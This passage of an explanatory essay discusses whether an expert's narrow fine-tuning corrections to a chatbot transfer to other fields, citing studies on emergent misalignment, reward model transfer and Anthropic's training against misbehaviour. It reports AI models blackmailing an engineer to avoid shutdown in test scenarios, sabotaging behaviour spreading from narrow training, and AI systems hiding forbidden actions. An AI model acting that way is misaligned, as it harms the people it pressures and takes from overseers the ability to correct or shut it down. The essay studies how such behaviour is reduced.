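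It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to restore a model that had been trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also initially found an almost immediate recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths evened out, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

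Corrections in one narrow field can therefore change how a model behaves in every field. The physician's sound corrections are unlikely to do this, since correct health advice didn't. A few honest mistakes among thousands of sound corrections are probably not dangerous either, because the effect depended on the share of wrong answers.

Her advice on beta-blockers is a less certain case. The wrong answers in these experiments came from a model instructed to give them, whereas she believed her advice, and most medical writing in early 2025 agreed with it. A model that had read about the later trials might take the same advice as a sign that the adviser was careless, but none of these experiments tested that.

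The developer should therefore test the retrained chatbot on many questions about subjects the physician never touched. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain nothing malicious, the developer can be 95 percent sure only that fewer than 1 percent of the chatbot's answers are malicious. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day could still give thousands of malicious ones.

If a test reveals a problem, deleting the corrections that seem responsible may not solve it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. These traits came largely from the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts from training didn't.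 Most of the words in the physician's edited answers also come from a model, and its drafts could pass on a trait she has no reason to notice in any single answer.

### Reward models outside their own dataset

Under-application, where a chatbot fails to apply a correction to a new task, is harder to notice than a plan to rob a bank, because the chatbot carries on as before. Le and colleagues, whose reward models did well on their own dataset and worse on others, studied a version of it in weak-to-strong training. In this set-up, researchers train a larger model under a smaller one's supervision to imitate a future in which people supervise models that know more than they do. On most subjects outside medicine, the physician may already be supervising such a model.

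Le and colleagues split each preference dataset in half and trained a small reward model on the labels in one half. The small model then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that answer A is better. A model several times larger was trained on those probabilities alone, and both models were tested on other datasets with the same general aim. The table shows how often Llama models chose the preferred answer after training on HelpSteer3, the dataset of human feedback and edits.

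| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large student, trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Large model, trained on each test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student did well enough on HelpSteer3 to satisfy a developer who tested it on nothing else, but on Anthropic Helpful it was hardly better than a coin toss and 18 points behind a model trained directly on that dataset. The teacher's mistakes explain less than half of that gap, because a large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels was still almost 12 points behind. Across all moves between datasets, the student's gap averaged 6.4 points, and 5.2 of those remained with the original labels. Better supervision in one area therefore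 did little for performance in another. Even if all the physician's medication corrections were perfect, the reward model could still judge tax answers badly.

Le and colleagues use three measures of transfer. Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset used for training, here 1.7 points. Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset, here 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus anything the student lost on the original dataset. This penalty matters for methods such as SEAM, in which the larger model writes reasons based on principles to help the small one choose labels. SEAM gained 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.7 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7. All three measures compare the student with its teacher, so a student can score positively and still be nearly useless, as the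 54.4 percent shows.

Their partial remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps the student close to its original internal representations. For each token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. ANCHOR runs every training answer through the student and through a frozen copy of the student from before training. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two lists

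ANCHOR is based on the idea that the original model already represents good and bad answers in broadly useful ways, which narrow training can distort. With ANCHOR, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 77.6 percent on HelpSteer3 and from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on Anthropic Helpful. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, which suggests that the pull toward the original model should be gentle.

ANCHOR mainly reduced the part of the average gap caused by the teacher's imperfect labels, from 1.15 points to 0.23. The other 5.2 points remained. In one case, with a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, the student did worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful even with ANCHOR.

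Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in what the labellers wanted rather than from a failure of learning. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and different people labelled the two datasets under different instructions. If two groups want different things from an answer, a model that correctly learns one group's preferences won't match the other's. The physician and a tax adviser could also want different things from an answer.

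### Training on advice and reasons

The most encouraging evidence on transfer comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could achieve its goal unethically. In one, the agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing the engineer responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

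They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. They then had a model write better examples under instructions such as "be transparent", and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in these examples acted the same way but explained its ethical reasons more often. Finally, they trained it on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

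| Training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, with reasons | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

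To produce the advice, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, misaligned behaviour was 19 percent, barely lower than with no training. Changing the subject of the training data wasn't enough, and the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the topic.

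Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in a related experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations produced a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report good transfer with a different method. For ten failures such as deception and sycophancy, AI agents searched for training methods that improved scores on several safety tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on larger models. The agents could do this because each failure already had public tests, whereas the physician's standard has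 none outside the cases she has judged.

Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads interpretability research at Anthropic and wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The claim is a judgment from experience, not a controlled result, but events support it. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet Lindsey still lists recent cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.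 Good transfer is possible, but a developer shouldn't assume it without testing.

### What one expert can supply alone

The physician can give reasons for her edits. An edit that says "ask your prescriber first" teaches the chatbot only a phrase. If she adds that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous and that the prescriber knows why the patient takes them, the chatbot has reasons that also apply to epilepsy tablets but not to a patient whose face is swelling. She should give her reasons case by case, since experts' general descriptions of their criteria sometimes made models less accurate. She can't write the millions of tokens that Anthropic used, but a model can draft them from her written standard while she checks samples.

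The expert can supply varied cases only within medicine. These can include epilepsy, emergencies, anxious patients and students who just want to know how a drug works, and a model can reword them or place them in longer conversations. She can also invent questions about tax or grief, but she has no special skill in answering them, so someone from those fields has to judge whether her rule helps there.

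Transfer also seems easier when the model already represents the rule. The toxic persona spread widely because GPT-4o already had a representation of a bad character, and good rules may spread for the same reason. The physician can't create such a representation with a few hundred edits, but she can word her rule to connect with an existing one. "Don't advise someone to drop a safeguard before they know what it is for" probably matches more of a model's training text than "mention the cardiologist". Before any training, the developer can test a rule with little effort by putting it in the prompt and seeing whether the model applies it sensibly to fifty new questions. If the model can't apply the rule when the prompt states it, it is unlikely to learn the rule from her corrections.

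A developer with only one expert may be better off not trying to extend her corrections beyond her field. Following the logic of C3PO, it can treat questions outside medicine, such as those about tax or grief, as out of scope and train the chatbot to keep its original answers to them. The chatbot would lose any benefit her standard might have had on those subjects, and the developer would still need to test them for unrelated changes. But the physician would no longer set the standard for questions she can't judge, and a tax adviser could correct the tax answers.
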